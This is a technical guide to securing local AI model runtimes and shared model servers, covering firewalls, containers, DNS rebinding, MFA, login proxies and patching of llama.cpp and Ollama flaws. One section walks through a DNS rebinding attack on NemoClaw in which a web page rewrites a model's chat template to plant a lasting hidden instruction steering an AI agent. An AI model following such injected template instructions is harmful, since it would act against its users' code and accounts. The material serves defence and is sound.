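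People usually open the port to use a model from another machine. A developer can instead reach a workstation from a laptop through SSH, the standard program for encrypted remote login. The command `ssh -L 11434:127.0.0.1:11434 workstation` makes the workstation's Ollama available on the laptop's loopback address, provided no other program on the laptop is using that port. Ollama stays on loopback at both ends, and the developer has to log in to the workstation first.

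Binding the runtime to loopback does not protect it from exposure through a tunnel service such as ngrok or Cloudflare Tunnel. The tunnel program runs on the same machine, so it can connect to the runtime locally and make it reachable at a public web address through an outbound connection. Cornelißen points out that Ollama's examples for both services include no login, so the owner has to add one. Because the list of open ports still looks correct when a tunnel is running, an administrator should look for tunnel programs in the list of running processes.

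### The host firewall and containers

A host firewall, the one built into the operating system, protects the machine when someone changes the runtime's address later. On Windows, an administrator can block incoming connections to the usual Ollama and LM Studio ports with one PowerShell command:

`New-NetFirewallRule -DisplayName "Block model servers" -Direction Inbound -Protocol TCP -LocalPort 11434,1234 -Action Block`

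In Windows, an explicit block rule overrides an ordinary allow rule, so the block still applies if a user clicks "Allow" when the runtime first requests network access. The rule does not affect a chat window that uses loopback. It covers only the two ports it names, and a user can move the runtime to a different port. A stricter policy blocks all incoming connections except those the organization has approved. The built-in macOS firewall filters by program, not by port, so the administrator blocks incoming connections for each runtime.

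On Ubuntu, `ufw default deny incoming` sets the stricter policy of blocking incoming connections by default. The administrator has to allow remote login from the management network before turning the firewall on, or everyone may be locked out of a remote server.

Containers need a separate check because each has its own loopback address, and Ollama has to listen on `0.0.0.0` inside the container for anything outside to connect. Network exposure then depends on how the container engine publishes the port on the host. Ollama's Docker example uses `-p 11434:11434`, which opens the port on all the host's addresses. Blocking the port in ufw doesn't help, because Docker redirects the traffic before it reaches ufw's rules.

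The safe form is `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`, which publishes the port only on the host's loopback address. The same applies to port entries in Compose files, which describe groups of containers. `docker ps` shows the published address and port in its PORTS column. Cornelißen adds that before Docker 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network segment could sometimes reach a port published this way, so Docker needs to be up to date. If a container must accept outside connections, the network firewall or Docker's DOCKER-USER rules should restrict them.

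### How a web page can reach a local model server

A firewall that blocks every other machine still lets programs on the same machine talk to each other, including the browser, which runs code from every website the user visits. Browsers restrict that code with the same-origin policy, which lets a page freely read replies only from the protocol, name and port it came from (its origin). The policy identifies a server by its name, such as example.com, and ignores the IP address behind it.

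DNS rebinding exploits that gap. DNS translates domain names into IP addresses, and the owner of a name decides which address it resolves to. An attacker first points a name they own at a web server and later at the victim's machine, but the browser still treats both as the same site.

CVE-2026-65105, published in August 2026, is an example involving a local model. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, which limits what the agent can do to the computer. The agent can use a model in Ollama on the same machine. The sandbox runs in a container and could not reach the host's loopback address, so NemoClaw started Ollama on `0.0.0.0`. During installation, however, it printed "Using Ollama on localhost:11434", which suggests that Ollama was on the loopback address.

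Itach and Luz (2026), in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, describe the attack they developed at the company Oasis Security:

1. The victim opens a page on the attacker's site. The site uses port 11434, the same port as Ollama, because the port is part of the origin.
2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that the site's name leads to 127.0.0.1.
3. The page's code sends another request to the same name. The browser looks up the name again and connects to Ollama on the victim's machine.
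4. Ollama treats the request as legitimate and carries it out.

Ollama has two checks that should prevent the last step. The first reads the Host header, the part of a web request that names the site the browser is trying to reach. It accepts local names such as "localhost" and refuses the attacker's, but Ollama skips this check whenever it listens on an address other than loopback. The second compares the Host header with the Origin header, which names the site that sent the request. After rebinding, both contain the attacker's name, so the request appears to come from Ollama's own page.

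The page could then use the whole interface, including the operations that delete or replace models. Itach and Luz used it to alter a model's chat template. They had first considered a hidden system prompt, but OpenClaw sends its own, which overrides the one stored with the model. The template applies to every message, whatever the agent sends. In their demonstration, a single visit to the page added an instruction that continued to affect the agent's answers. The model's name and size looked unchanged. The sandbox limited what the agent could do to the computer, but not what it could do with the source code and cloud accounts it was allowed to use.

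NVIDIA rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The rating is for an attack from a neighboring network that needs no action by the user, so it fits a simpler attack in which another device on the same Wi-Fi connects directly to the open port. NVIDIA lists information disclosure and denial of service as the possible effects, but not alteration of the model.

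Reports disagree about which version contains the fix. eSecurity Planet says NVIDIA's bulletin lists Linux versions up to 0.0.25 as affected but also links the fix to 0.0.25. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that Luz gave version 0.0.35 as the fix for macOS and Linux. Administrators should require at least 0.0.35. NVIDIA's documentation for that version, *Use a Local Inference Server*, says Ollama stays on loopback on most systems and containers reach it through a proxy that checks a secret token.

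When Ollama runs on the Windows host, NemoClaw still sets it to listen on `0.0.0.0`, according to the same documentation. Luz said there was no fix for Windows, only a warning during installation. If the port list on a Windows machine shows Ollama listening on `0.0.0.0` after NemoClaw is installed, nobody should browse the web on that machine while Ollama is running.

The Hacker News knew of no attacks as of August 25. The DTU decoys later received a request to create a model whose name contained the number 65105 and the word "poison", and ended in a number that can be read as a timestamp for September 18. Someone had added the flaw to a set of tests within four weeks, but the request came directly over the internet, so it does not show that anyone had used the browser attack.

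### What each protection stops

Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, reported that Ollama before version 0.1.29 was vulnerable to DNS rebinding even when it listened only on loopback, because it did not check the Host header. The attack could take as little as three seconds once the victim had opened a malicious page. Ollama added the check in March 2024, and loopback binding now helps against rebinding mainly because it keeps that check enabled.

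| Protection | Another machine connects directly | An ordinary web page sends requests | A web page uses DNS rebinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback binding | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it alone, but keeps Ollama's Host check on |
| Host firewall | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Host check | Does not stop it, since the sender can write any name | Does not stop it | Stops it |
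| Origin check | Does not stop it | Stops it, unless the owner has allowed every site | Does not stop it |
| Browser permission | Has no effect | Asks the user first | Should ask the user first |

The `OLLAMA_ORIGINS` setting controls which sites pass the origin check. Some users set it to `*` to make a browser extension work, but this allows every site, so any page can reach the model server without DNS rebinding. The baseline should name the approved extension or site instead.

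The newest protection is a browser permission. Since version 142, released in 2025, Chrome asks the user before a public website may connect to the local network or to loopback. The browser checks the address it is about to contact, so changing the DNS record should not avoid the prompt. The protection still depends on the user's answer and on the browser. Oasis, for example, tested its full attack in Firefox on macOS. An organization should test the browsers it has installed and use the permission in addition to the Host check.

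Some networks also filter out DNS replies that point to local addresses. Doussot advises against relying on this as the main defense. The filter doesn't protect a laptop that uses a hotel's DNS service.

### Firewall rules for the 10 shared servers

The shared servers have to accept connections, but Ollama doesn't need to listen on the network. Each server can run a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests on port 443, checks the login and passes them to Ollama on loopback. The proxy has to replace the Host header with a local name, or Ollama will reject the request. Because this bypasses Ollama's check of the header, the proxy should reject any request that doesn't use the server's proper name.

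The organization puts the 10 servers in their own segment, with a firewall between it and every other network. In the example below, the servers have addresses in 10.20.30.0/24, and staff allowed to use the models are in 10.10.0.0/16. Administrators connect through one management machine, 10.40.0.5, which requires MFA. The firewall applies the first rule that matches and allows replies to permitted connections.

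| Rule | From | To | Port | Action | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff, 10.10.0.0/16 | Servers | TCP 443 | Allow | Requests through the login proxy |
| 2 | Management machine, 10.40.0.5 | Servers | TCP 22 | Allow | Administration |
| 3 | Servers | Internal mirror, 10.50.0.10 | TCP 443 | Allow | Approved models, runtime versions and drivers |
| 4 | Servers | Internal DNS and time server, 10.50.0.2 | TCP and UDP 53; UDP 123 | Allow | Names and clock |
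| 5 | Servers | Log and EDR collector, 10.50.0.20 | TCP 443 and 6514 | Allow | Monitoring |
| 6 | Any | Servers | Any | Deny and log | Everything else coming in |
| 7 | Servers | Any | Any | Deny and log | Everything else going out |

None of the rules lists port 11434, so if someone changes OLLAMA_HOST on a server, rule 6 still blocks the port from other networks. Rule 6 can't block the other nine servers, because traffic within a segment normally doesn't pass through the firewall at its edge. Each server's host firewall therefore has to accept connections to port 443 only from staff and to port 22 only from the management machine. A group that spreads one large model over several servers needs an exception for those servers and the ports the runtime uses.

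Rule 7 would block much of the activity that the scans and decoys recorded. A server under this rule could not have fetched a model from an attacker's address, as 1,817 of the servers in Rapid7's data apparently did. A cryptocurrency miner could not connect to its mining pool, and an intruder could not use Ollama's push operation to send files to an outside registry.

Using the internal mirror in rule 3 is safer than letting servers reach Ollama's public registry. Anyone can open an account there, and Itach and Luz report that an intruder can upload to ollama.com under the victim's account. A firewall that allows downloads from the public registry would normally allow those uploads too. An administrator copies reviewed models to the mirror, which should give the servers read-only access. This takes more work and will noticeably delay a team that changes models every week. For a small office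 with one server, a list of approved public registries is a reasonable compromise, and it still blocks downloads from bare IP addresses and throwaway registries.

A compromised machine can still send out small amounts of data inside the names it looks up, because an internal DNS server usually passes unknown names on to the internet. The DNS server should answer the 10 servers only for names they need. On a rented cloud server, the provider's credential service uses a special local address, and traffic to it may never pass through a network firewall. The host firewall should block the runtime's account from reaching that address, since some senders in the DTU study tried to make Ollama fetch credentials from such a service.

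### Tests from inside and outside the segment

The administrator should test the rules from every position that they treat differently. For most of the tests, this command is enough:

`curl -m 5 http://ADDRESS:11434/api/tags`

It requests the model list and times out after five seconds. If the reply contains the word "models", the interface is open, even if the list is empty. The table shows the expected results for each of the 10 servers.

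| Where the tester is | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| On the server | List the listening ports | Port 11434 on 127.0.0.1 only |
| On the server | Ask for the model list under a false host name | Refusal |
| On another of the 10 servers | Connect to ports 11434, 443 and 22 | All fail |
| On the staff network | Connect to port 11434 | Fails |
| On the staff network | Connect to port 443 without logging in, then with a login | Refusal, then a normal answer |
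| On the guest Wi-Fi | Connect to port 443 | Fails |
| On a phone's mobile connection, without a VPN | Connect to ports 11434 and 443 at the organization's public addresses | Neither reaches a model server |
| On the server, using the runtime's account | Download an approved model from the mirror | Works |
| On the server, using the runtime's account | Connect to an outside website | Fails |

To test how the server handles a false host name, the administrator runs `curl -i -H "Host: example.com" http://127.0.0.1:11434/api/tags` on it. Ollama should return a 403 error. If it returns the model list instead, the Host check is off, and a rebinding attack could work. The same test is useful on laptops and workstations, where people browse the web.

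A connection may also fail because the server is off or the tester typed the wrong address. If the firewall blocked it, the firewall's log should show the attempt and the rule that applied. If no firewall log covers the path, the tester can briefly run a harmless web server on the same port of a spare machine, with a rule that allows the connection, and confirm that the test detects the server.

A timeout from outside does not prove that the model is unreachable. Cornelißen recommends also checking IPv6 addresses, other ports, domain names, proxies, tunnels and rented servers set up "just for testing". The inventory helps with most of these, but a forgotten rented server may appear only on a credit card statement. All the tests need repeating after a change to the firewall, Docker or the runtime, because any of these changes can reopen a port.

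If a test finds an open server, the administrator should close the port and compare the model list with the models the team installed. Rapid7 advises treating a server with an unexplained model as compromised. Deleting the model is not enough. Cornelißen suggests disconnecting the server and saving the model list, the logs and, if possible, the disk before anyone cleans up. The team then uses a clean machine to replace every password and key the server could read, and revokes the server's key in its Ollama account. After that, the team rebuilds the server and checks connected systems. If personal data may have leaked, the data protection officer needs to know on the first day, because European data protection law can require the organization to report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it.

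## Authentication and MFA

MFA protects logins made by people, but requests to Ollama on port 11434 don't go through a login screen. Even if a laptop's owner signs in to Windows with a password and a hardware key, another machine can still delete a model when Ollama is listening on the network.

Paganini describes a September 2026 scan of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which 2%, or roughly 735, had a web-level login. Mysterium VPN ran the scan and, as a VPN company, has a commercial interest in such findings. The figure doesn't describe AI servers in general, since the scan would miss servers behind a firewall. A check for a web-level login may also miss applications with their own login page.

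### What the runtimes offer

Some runtimes can require an API key or token, a long secret string that a program sends with each request. None of the runtimes in the table requires one for its local interface by default.

| Runtime | Login the owner can turn on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | None for the local interface | Needs a proxy for any shared use |
| LM Studio | API tokens, from version 0.4.0 | The owner has to switch on "Require Authentication" |
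| llama.cpp server | API key | The key doesn't identify a person |
| vLLM | API key | The key covers only some paths |

According to LM Studio's *Authentication*, the owner can name each token, set its permissions, and edit or delete it later. The owner can then revoke one program's access without affecting the others.

vLLM's key protects less than its name suggests. vLLM's *Security* explains that the key covers only addresses on the server that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference. A request to /v1/chat/completions fails without the key, but the same server also answers at /invocations, which gives access to the same model with no key. Other unprotected paths can pause the server or update the model's weights. vLLM also has an optional second interface, gRPC, with no authentication or encryption. It stays off unless the owner starts it with `--grpc-port`.

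vLLM therefore recommends a reverse proxy that passes on only a list of approved paths. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, which covers another model server, also recommends a proxy for encryption and user authorization.

### Where MFA belongs

On a laptop, MFA at the device login helps protect the conversations and documents that a runtime leaves on the disk. The disk also needs encryption, or a thief can read it without logging in. For shared servers, guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre calls for keeping administrators separate from ordinary users. It also calls for MFA and a privileged access workstation, a machine reserved for administration. In the 400-machine example, the management machine at 10.40.0.5 has this role.

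The VPN needs MFA because it can put a remote visitor on the staff network, and the firewall lets that network reach the shared servers. In November 2026 the security company CloudSEK described the working files of an affiliate of Rhysida, a group that supplies ransomware to partners. The affiliate used an AI coding agent, but ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* traces each confirmed break-in to an ordinary weakness: a VPN account with a leaked password and no MFA, a management service that still had its default password, or unpatched software.

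IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) reports that the affiliate tried an employee's credentials on a Brazilian court's VPN and was asked for a second factor. MFA apparently blocked that login, but the court later confirmed a file leak, and CloudSEK considers this affiliate the most likely source. IntelFusions advises requiring MFA on every VPN account, including guest accounts.

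MFA can also fail while it appears to be on. Between February and March 2026, attackers guessed passwords for SonicWall VPN devices and used a flaw, CVE-2024-12802, to skip the second factor. SecurityBrief Asia reports that some of the devices looked patched, but certain older models needed six more manual steps after the update. Capraro and Luikey of the security company ReliaQuest traced the bypass to logins that use a user principal name, which looks like an email address. To fix this, the administrator has to delete the old directory configuration and rebuild it without that format. Such a device would have passed a version check, but testing a login with each accepted username format could have exposed the problem.

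MFA enrollment also needs protection. Darktrace describes a SonicWall portal where VPN users could set up one-time codes. If a stolen password is enough to open such a portal, the thief can register their own phone as the second factor. The help desk should verify a person's identity before the first enrollment, and later changes should require a factor the person has already enrolled.

The proxy in front of a shared server gets MFA through the organization's staff login, as described below. Accounts at model registries also need MFA because someone who takes over an account may be able to publish models under its name or download private ones. MFA on the account doesn't stop someone from using an API key they have already copied. Ollama states that its keys do not expire, so the owner has to revoke any key that leaks or is no longer in use.

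Accounts that publish or sign software should have the strongest MFA, because one stolen login can affect everyone who installs the next release. LiteLLM, which makes an AI gateway, had to withdraw tampered releases and replace a signing key.

### Codes, push approvals and passkeys

| Method | What the user does | What happens on a fake login page |
|---|---|---|
| One-time code | Types a short code from an app or text message | The attacker can pass the code to the real site before it expires |
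| Push approval | Approves a request on a phone | The attacker starts a real login, and the user may approve it |
| Passkey | Unlocks a key on a phone, computer or hardware device | The passkey for the real site does not work on the fake one |

A passkey uses the same kind of key pair as a digital signature. The site stores the public key. At login, the site sends a random value, and the user's device uses the private key to sign that value together with data that identifies the site. The browser ties the passkey to the site's domain name, so a page with a different domain name can't obtain a signature that the real site would accept, even if the user doesn't notice the wrong address.

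NIST's digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025 as SP 800-63-4, do not classify codes that users type by hand as phishing-resistant. They also no longer allow push requests that a user can approve with a tap after comparing two numbers. Attackers exploited simple approvals by sending requests until a tired user accepted one. Typing a number from the login screen into the phone makes this harder, but a fake page can display the number too. At the middle of NIST's three assurance levels, a service must offer a phishing-resistant option. At the highest level, it must require one with a private key that cannot leave the device, which rules out passkeys that sync between devices.

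Even the weaker MFA methods are much better than a password alone. A 2023 study by Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that MFA cut the risk of compromise for Microsoft business accounts by 99.2% overall and by 98.6% where the password had leaked. Authenticator apps did better than text messages. Microsoft sells MFA, and the study predates many current phishing tools, so its figures are weak evidence about how well MFA would stop a targeted attack on an administrator.

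The organization should require hardware keys for administrators and for anyone who publishes or signs software, and passkeys for other staff. One-time codes are acceptable during the months of transition. If an account still accepts a texted code as a fallback, an attacker can choose that option, so the organization must remove the fallback once everyone has a passkey and a spare.

### How the proxy admits a user

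With single sign-on, staff use one account for many services. The proxy relies on an identity provider, the service that holds those accounts and checks the second factor. Under the common OpenID Connect standard, a login to a shared server works like this:

1. A user opens the server's web address. The proxy finds no valid session and redirects the browser to the identity provider.
2. The user signs in there with a passkey.
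3. The identity provider sends the browser back to the proxy with a code that works once and soon expires.
4. The proxy exchanges the code for a signed token over its own connection to the provider. The token identifies the user and can list the user's groups. The proxy checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the provider issued the token for this proxy.
5. If the user belongs to an approved group, the proxy gives the browser a session cookie, a secret that the browser includes in later requests.
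6. For each request, the proxy checks the cookie and the path, logs the user's name and forwards the request to Ollama on loopback.

For step 4, the 10 servers need a firewall rule that allows outbound connections to the identity provider on port 443. The administrator has to add it before rule 7, which blocks all other outbound traffic.

A thief who copies the session cookie can use it without a passkey, so sessions should end after a working day at most, and administrators need a way to end one sooner. People with an account on the server can also bypass the proxy by connecting to Ollama on loopback, so ordinary users should have no remote login to these servers.

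### How programs authenticate

A nightly job can't approve an MFA prompt on a phone. At the University of Stavanger in Norway, programs instead send a key with each request to a shared Ollama server. The university's example code reads the key from an environment variable, which keeps it out of the source code.

Each program should have its own token, with a named owner and only the permissions it needs. For example, a job that summarizes support tickets could ask the identity provider for a token that lasts 15 minutes, works on one server and allows only chat requests. If someone finds that token in a log the next day, it will have expired. The program still needs a credential to obtain new tokens, which should be kept in a secrets manager or, better, in hardware that won't export it.

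Existing software has some of these features. According to PyTorch's documentation, its TorchServe model server has separate keys for using and managing models, which expire after 60 minutes by default. aulendurforge's open-source gateway for vLLM stores hashes of its keys and limits each key to certain paths. The gateway connects to vLLM with a separate key, so users never need vLLM's own key.

How quickly access can be revoked depends on the kind of token. If the proxy looks up each key in a database, deleting the key can revoke access immediately. A proxy can verify a signed token without contacting the identity provider, which is faster, but the token may then work until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account. A short token lifetime limits the delay. Immediate revocation requires the proxy to check the token's status with the provider or keep a list of revoked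 tokens.

### Users and model managers

Ollama's interface makes no distinction between asking a question and deleting a model, so the proxy has to make it.

| Permission | Ollama paths | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for output | /api/chat, /api/generate, /api/embed, /v1/chat/completions | Users and approved programs |
| See available models | /api/tags | Users and approved programs |
| Manage models | /api/pull, /api/create, /api/copy, /api/push, /api/delete, /api/blobs | Administrators |

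The proxy should accept only the paths in the first two rows and refuse everything else. A list of forbidden paths would be riskier, because a new Ollama version could add a management operation that the list omits. Administrators don't need the proxy, because they can log in to the server through the management machine and run Ollama's commands there.

A user authorized to request output can still overload the server. By default, vLLM allows up to 16,384 separate answers per request. For public servers, vLLM suggests a limit such as 64 or 128, set through `VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES`. The proxy can also limit how many requests each user sends.

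### The proxy as a target

Many organizations use an AI gateway, a proxy that can also forward requests to paid models. Microsoft (2026) notes that LiteLLM, a common gateway, may hold keys for model providers, its own master key and database credentials. Microsoft investigated a compromise that probably began with an exposed LiteLLM gateway.

Some owners of LiteLLM gateways never set the master key or leave the example value in place. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz tested 3,074 gateways in February and that 294 accepted the example key from the setup guide. On 191 of those, the owner had set no key, so any value would have worked. Before version 1.82.0-stable, a LiteLLM gateway that started without a master key gave every request full administrator rights.

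A strong key doesn't help if the code that checks it is faulty. Rapid7 lists CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM's key check that could let someone without a valid key read the gateway's database. Version 1.83.7 fixes it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes other flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator. The 10 servers run only local models, so a plain reverse proxy with single sign-on is safer than LiteLLM. It has no provider keys to steal and fewer functions to attack, but it still needs patches.

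### Tests for logins and permissions

The administrator needs a test account with ordinary rights and a token made for the test. The first two tests should request output from a model, because some servers leave health checks open to everyone by design.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Send a request without credentials | Refusal, or a redirect to the staff login |
| Send a made-up key, then the example key from the product's documentation | Both fail |
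| Enter a correct password but no second factor, with each accepted form of username | No access |
| Ask for output as a normal user | A normal answer |
| Try to create a model as a normal user | Refusal, and no new model in the list |
| On vLLM, ask for /version through the proxy | Refusal |
| Use a token, revoke it, then use it again | The first request works and the second fails |

The error code depends on the product. Red Hat's *Chapter 12. Configuring API key authentication* gives 401 for a missing key and 403 for an invalid one, while OpenClaw's guide links 401 to a wrong LM Studio token. A 200 response usually means success, but some proxies also return 200 with a login page, so the tester should read the response body.

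This command tests whether a normal user can create a model:

`curl -i -H "Authorization: Bearer $USER_TOKEN" -d '{"model":"access-test","from":"APPROVED_MODEL"}' https://SERVER/api/create`

The tester replaces APPROVED_MODEL with the name of a model already on the server. If the name is wrong, Ollama might reject the request because it can't find the model, and the tester could mistake that error for a working permission check. The proxy's log should show that the proxy refused the request without forwarding it to Ollama.

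For the last test, the tester should repeat the request every minute and record when it first fails. If the organization allows signed tokens to work for 15 minutes after revocation, the test passes if the request first fails after 12 minutes. If a token still works the next morning, it probably has no expiry date, or the proxy isn't checking the date.

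## Patching runtimes, drivers and bundled copies

An approved user's request passes through a login proxy to the runtime, where it can still exploit a flaw. Only a patch removes the flaw. A machine that runs local models has at least six layers to patch, and different suppliers update them on different schedules.

| Layer | Who supplies the fix | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Microsoft, Apple or the Linux distribution | The new kernel waits for a restart |
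| Graphics driver | The GPU's maker or the Linux distribution | The old driver stays loaded until a restart |
| Container toolkit | The GPU's maker | Nobody has it on a list |
| Runtime | Ollama, LM Studio, or the llama.cpp or vLLM project | Someone updates one copy and misses another |
| Python packages | Many separate projects | Each Python environment has its own copies |
| llama.cpp inside other applications | The application's maker | The fix arrives late or never |

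NVIDIA's container toolkit gives containers access to the GPU and does part of this with full administrator rights on the host. In 2025 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a hostile container take over the host.

Python packages matter most on servers that run vLLM, which is a Python package and loads many others. One optional add-on, LMCache, stores intermediate results so that vLLM can reuse them. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes CVE-2026-105192, which anyone can exploit without a login if LMCache's multiprocess server listens on an address that other machines can reach. In October there was no fix, so owners could only move the server to loopback or remove the add-on. An inventory that listed only vLLM would not have shown that LMCache was installed.

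vLLM had a flaw of its own that month. According to Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, attackers without a login could use up a server's memory through the Nemotron-VL models. Versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x have the flaw, CVE-2026-116177, and 0.25.0 fixes it.

### How a fixed flaw survives in another application

Jan contains its own copy of llama.cpp, so when llama.cpp's developers fix a flaw, Jan stays vulnerable until its maker imports the new code, then rebuilds, tests and releases the application, and the user installs the update. Updating a separate copy of llama.cpp on the same laptop does not fix the one inside Jan. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) counts hundreds of smaller projects built on llama.cpp, in addition to the well-known applications.

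Fixes to a project's code don't always reach the apps that copied it. The llama.cpp project used to publish sample code for Android apps, and dozens of projects copied it. The sample could free a model's memory while another part of the app was still using it, which let an attacker run code with the app's rights. llama.cpp removed the old code in build b7446 in December 2025, but this did not fix the copies. Tokarev and Itach advise developers to replace the copied code and warn that the new sample still lacks some of the necessary locking.

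A flaw may also be in an optional part of llama.cpp that an application leaves out, or in code that the application's maker wrote. For example, NIST's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* places Ollama's memory leak in two of Ollama's own source files, so a new build of llama.cpp would not have fixed it.

Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, recommends starting with a list of the applications that include llama.cpp indirectly. The file searches in the inventory provide this list. The administrator then has to find out which build each application contains. LM Studio shows the version of its llama.cpp engine separately from its own, but many applications show only their own version number. If the maker can't name the build, the organization should assume the copy is vulnerable and decide whether it needs the application.

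### How the Ollama flaw leaked memory

Cyera, a data security company, named CVE-2026-7482 "Bleeding Llama". The flaw was in Ollama's quantization step, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. A GGUF file lists the size and position of each tensor, or block of weights, and Ollama did not check those figures. If a file listed a tensor as 1,000,000 bytes but held only 1,000, Ollama would convert those 1,000 bytes and then the next 999,000 bytes of its own memory. It saved all of the result as weights in the new model. An attacker could then use the push operation to retrieve the model.

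Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reports that that memory could hold API keys, system prompts and conversations, along with source files and the output of other tools if a team connects a coding tool to the server. Version 0.17.1 checks the declared size against the real one before converting. The update can't undo earlier leaks, so Cyera also tells owners of exposed servers to replace their keys.

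### Why scanners missed it for two months

Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* gives most of the dates in the table. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which many scanners use.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | Dor Attias of Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama | |
| February 25 | Ollama acknowledges the flaw and ships the fix in 0.17.1 | 0 |
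| February 26 | Attias warns Ollama that owners won't know the update is about security | 1 |
| March 2 and 26 | Attias asks MITRE, which runs the CVE program, for a number and gets no answer | 5 and 29 |
| April 26 | Attias turns to Echo, a company that can also assign CVEs | 60 |
| April 28 | Echo assigns CVE-2026-7482 | 62 |
| May 1 | Echo publishes the flaw | 65 |
| May 4 | The record appears in the NVD | 68 |
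| May 5 | Cyera publishes its account | 69 |
| May 8 | GitHub reviews the entry in its own advisory database | 72 |

NewMaxx, citing Echo, says that the original release notes for 0.17.1 did not mention a security fix.

A vulnerability scanner lists the programs on a machine and looks up each name and version in a database of CVEs. On April 1, a scan of a machine with Ollama 0.17.0 would have found no matching CVE and reported no problem. Meanwhile, anyone could study the change in Ollama's public source code. Some scanners for software packages rely on GitHub's reviewed advisories, so they could not have reported the flaw until at least May 8 (GCVE, 2026).

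Another CVE was also published late. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) concerns a critical flaw that llama.cpp fixed in build b8585. VulnCheck, another company that assigns CVEs, reserved the number on April 7 but did not publish the record until August 21.

A published record can also be wrong. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* lists llama.cpp builds from b4882 up to, but not including, b8487 as affected by a flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026) gives the range as b5702 to b7653. A scanner would flag a machine with build b8000 if it used OSV's range and clear it if it used INCIBE's. Severity scores vary too. For Bleeding Llama, Cyera gives 9.1 out of 10, Echo gives 8.8, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* reports 9.3.

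The baseline should therefore require every runtime to be no more than 30 days behind the current release, regardless of CVEs. Under that rule, every machine would have had version 0.17.1 or later by March 27, a month before the flaw received a CVE number.

### The llama.cpp flaw of November 2026

llama.cpp has an optional program, the RPC server, that spreads one model's work over several machines. It listens on port 50052 and has no login. CVE-2026-137567 is a missing check on where the server writes data in memory, and anyone who can reach the port can use it to crash the server or run code there. According to Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, it affects builds b11450 to b12657. The project released the fix, b12658, on November 24, and VulnCheck disclosed the flaw two days later. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no public exploit,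 and the flaw was not in the US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities at the time.

A machine that never starts the RPC server is not at risk from this flaw. Patching alone is poor protection for machines that do use it, because serious flaws keep appearing in the same component. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes one that also let anyone who could reach the port run code, until it was fixed in build b8492. In August, a researcher's report of another weakness went unanswered until GitHub automatically closed it for inactivity, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026). The project's documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and says it should never run on an open network.

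The 400-machine organization's baseline should ban the program on laptops and workstations. If a group needs it to split a large model across shared servers, each server's host firewall should accept connections on port 50052 only from the other servers in that group.

### The ten flaws from DEF CON 34

Tokarev and Itach of Cyera presented ten more llama.cpp flaws at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026. They had examined the Android interface, llama.cpp's bundled web server (llama-server) and the code that reads a GGUF file's metadata. When they last checked, on June 1, build b9445 still had five of the ten flaws.

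The two most serious vulnerabilities are in llama-server's `--sleep-idle-seconds` option, which unloads the model after a quiet period to free memory. If a request arrives at the wrong moment, the server can keep using memory it has just released. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) says that an attacker can run code this way. About once in 100 attempts, Tokarev and Itach controlled which address the server read from, but they did not get as far as running code. Their result is reason enough to turn the option off, but it is weaker evidence than the severity score of 9.2 suggests.

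What an attacker needs determines which other controls help until a patch arrives.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Fix or workaround |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-137567 | A network connection to the RPC server | Build b12658 |
| CVE-2026-137057, which can hang llama-server and use up its memory | A network connection to llama-server | Build b12604 |
| CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 | A network connection to llama-server while the sleep option is on | Leave the option off |
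| CVE-2026-43630 | A malicious saved-state file and write access to the server's folder for such files | Build b8487, by the later of the two published ranges |
| CVE-2026-43629 | A malicious saved-state file | Load only files the server saved itself |
| CVE-2026-43627 | An application that passes unchecked numbers to llama.cpp | The application has to check them |
| Flaws in reading GGUF metadata | A malicious model file that someone loads | Current build; approved models only |
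| CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama | A network connection and a malicious model file, which the attacker uploads | Ollama 0.17.1 |

Averlon's *CVE-2026-43632* lists six web paths that lead to the second sleep flaw, including the one that converts text into tokens. A proxy that forwards only chat requests would block all six, but chat requests can still trigger the first sleep flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630* rates the direct harm from the saved-state flaw as low because an attacker must already be able to write to the server's disk. The leaked memory addresses could still help with a second attack.

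llama.cpp closed the report on the sleep option in May without fixing the flaw, and closed another report in January. Cyera has published its own patches for the five remaining flaws, but an organization that uses them has to maintain its own version of llama.cpp. Leaving the sleep option off is much less work. b12658 is newer but may not fix all ten flaws, so an administrator who wants to turn the option back on should first check the code for the specific fix.

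### How quickly attacks follow

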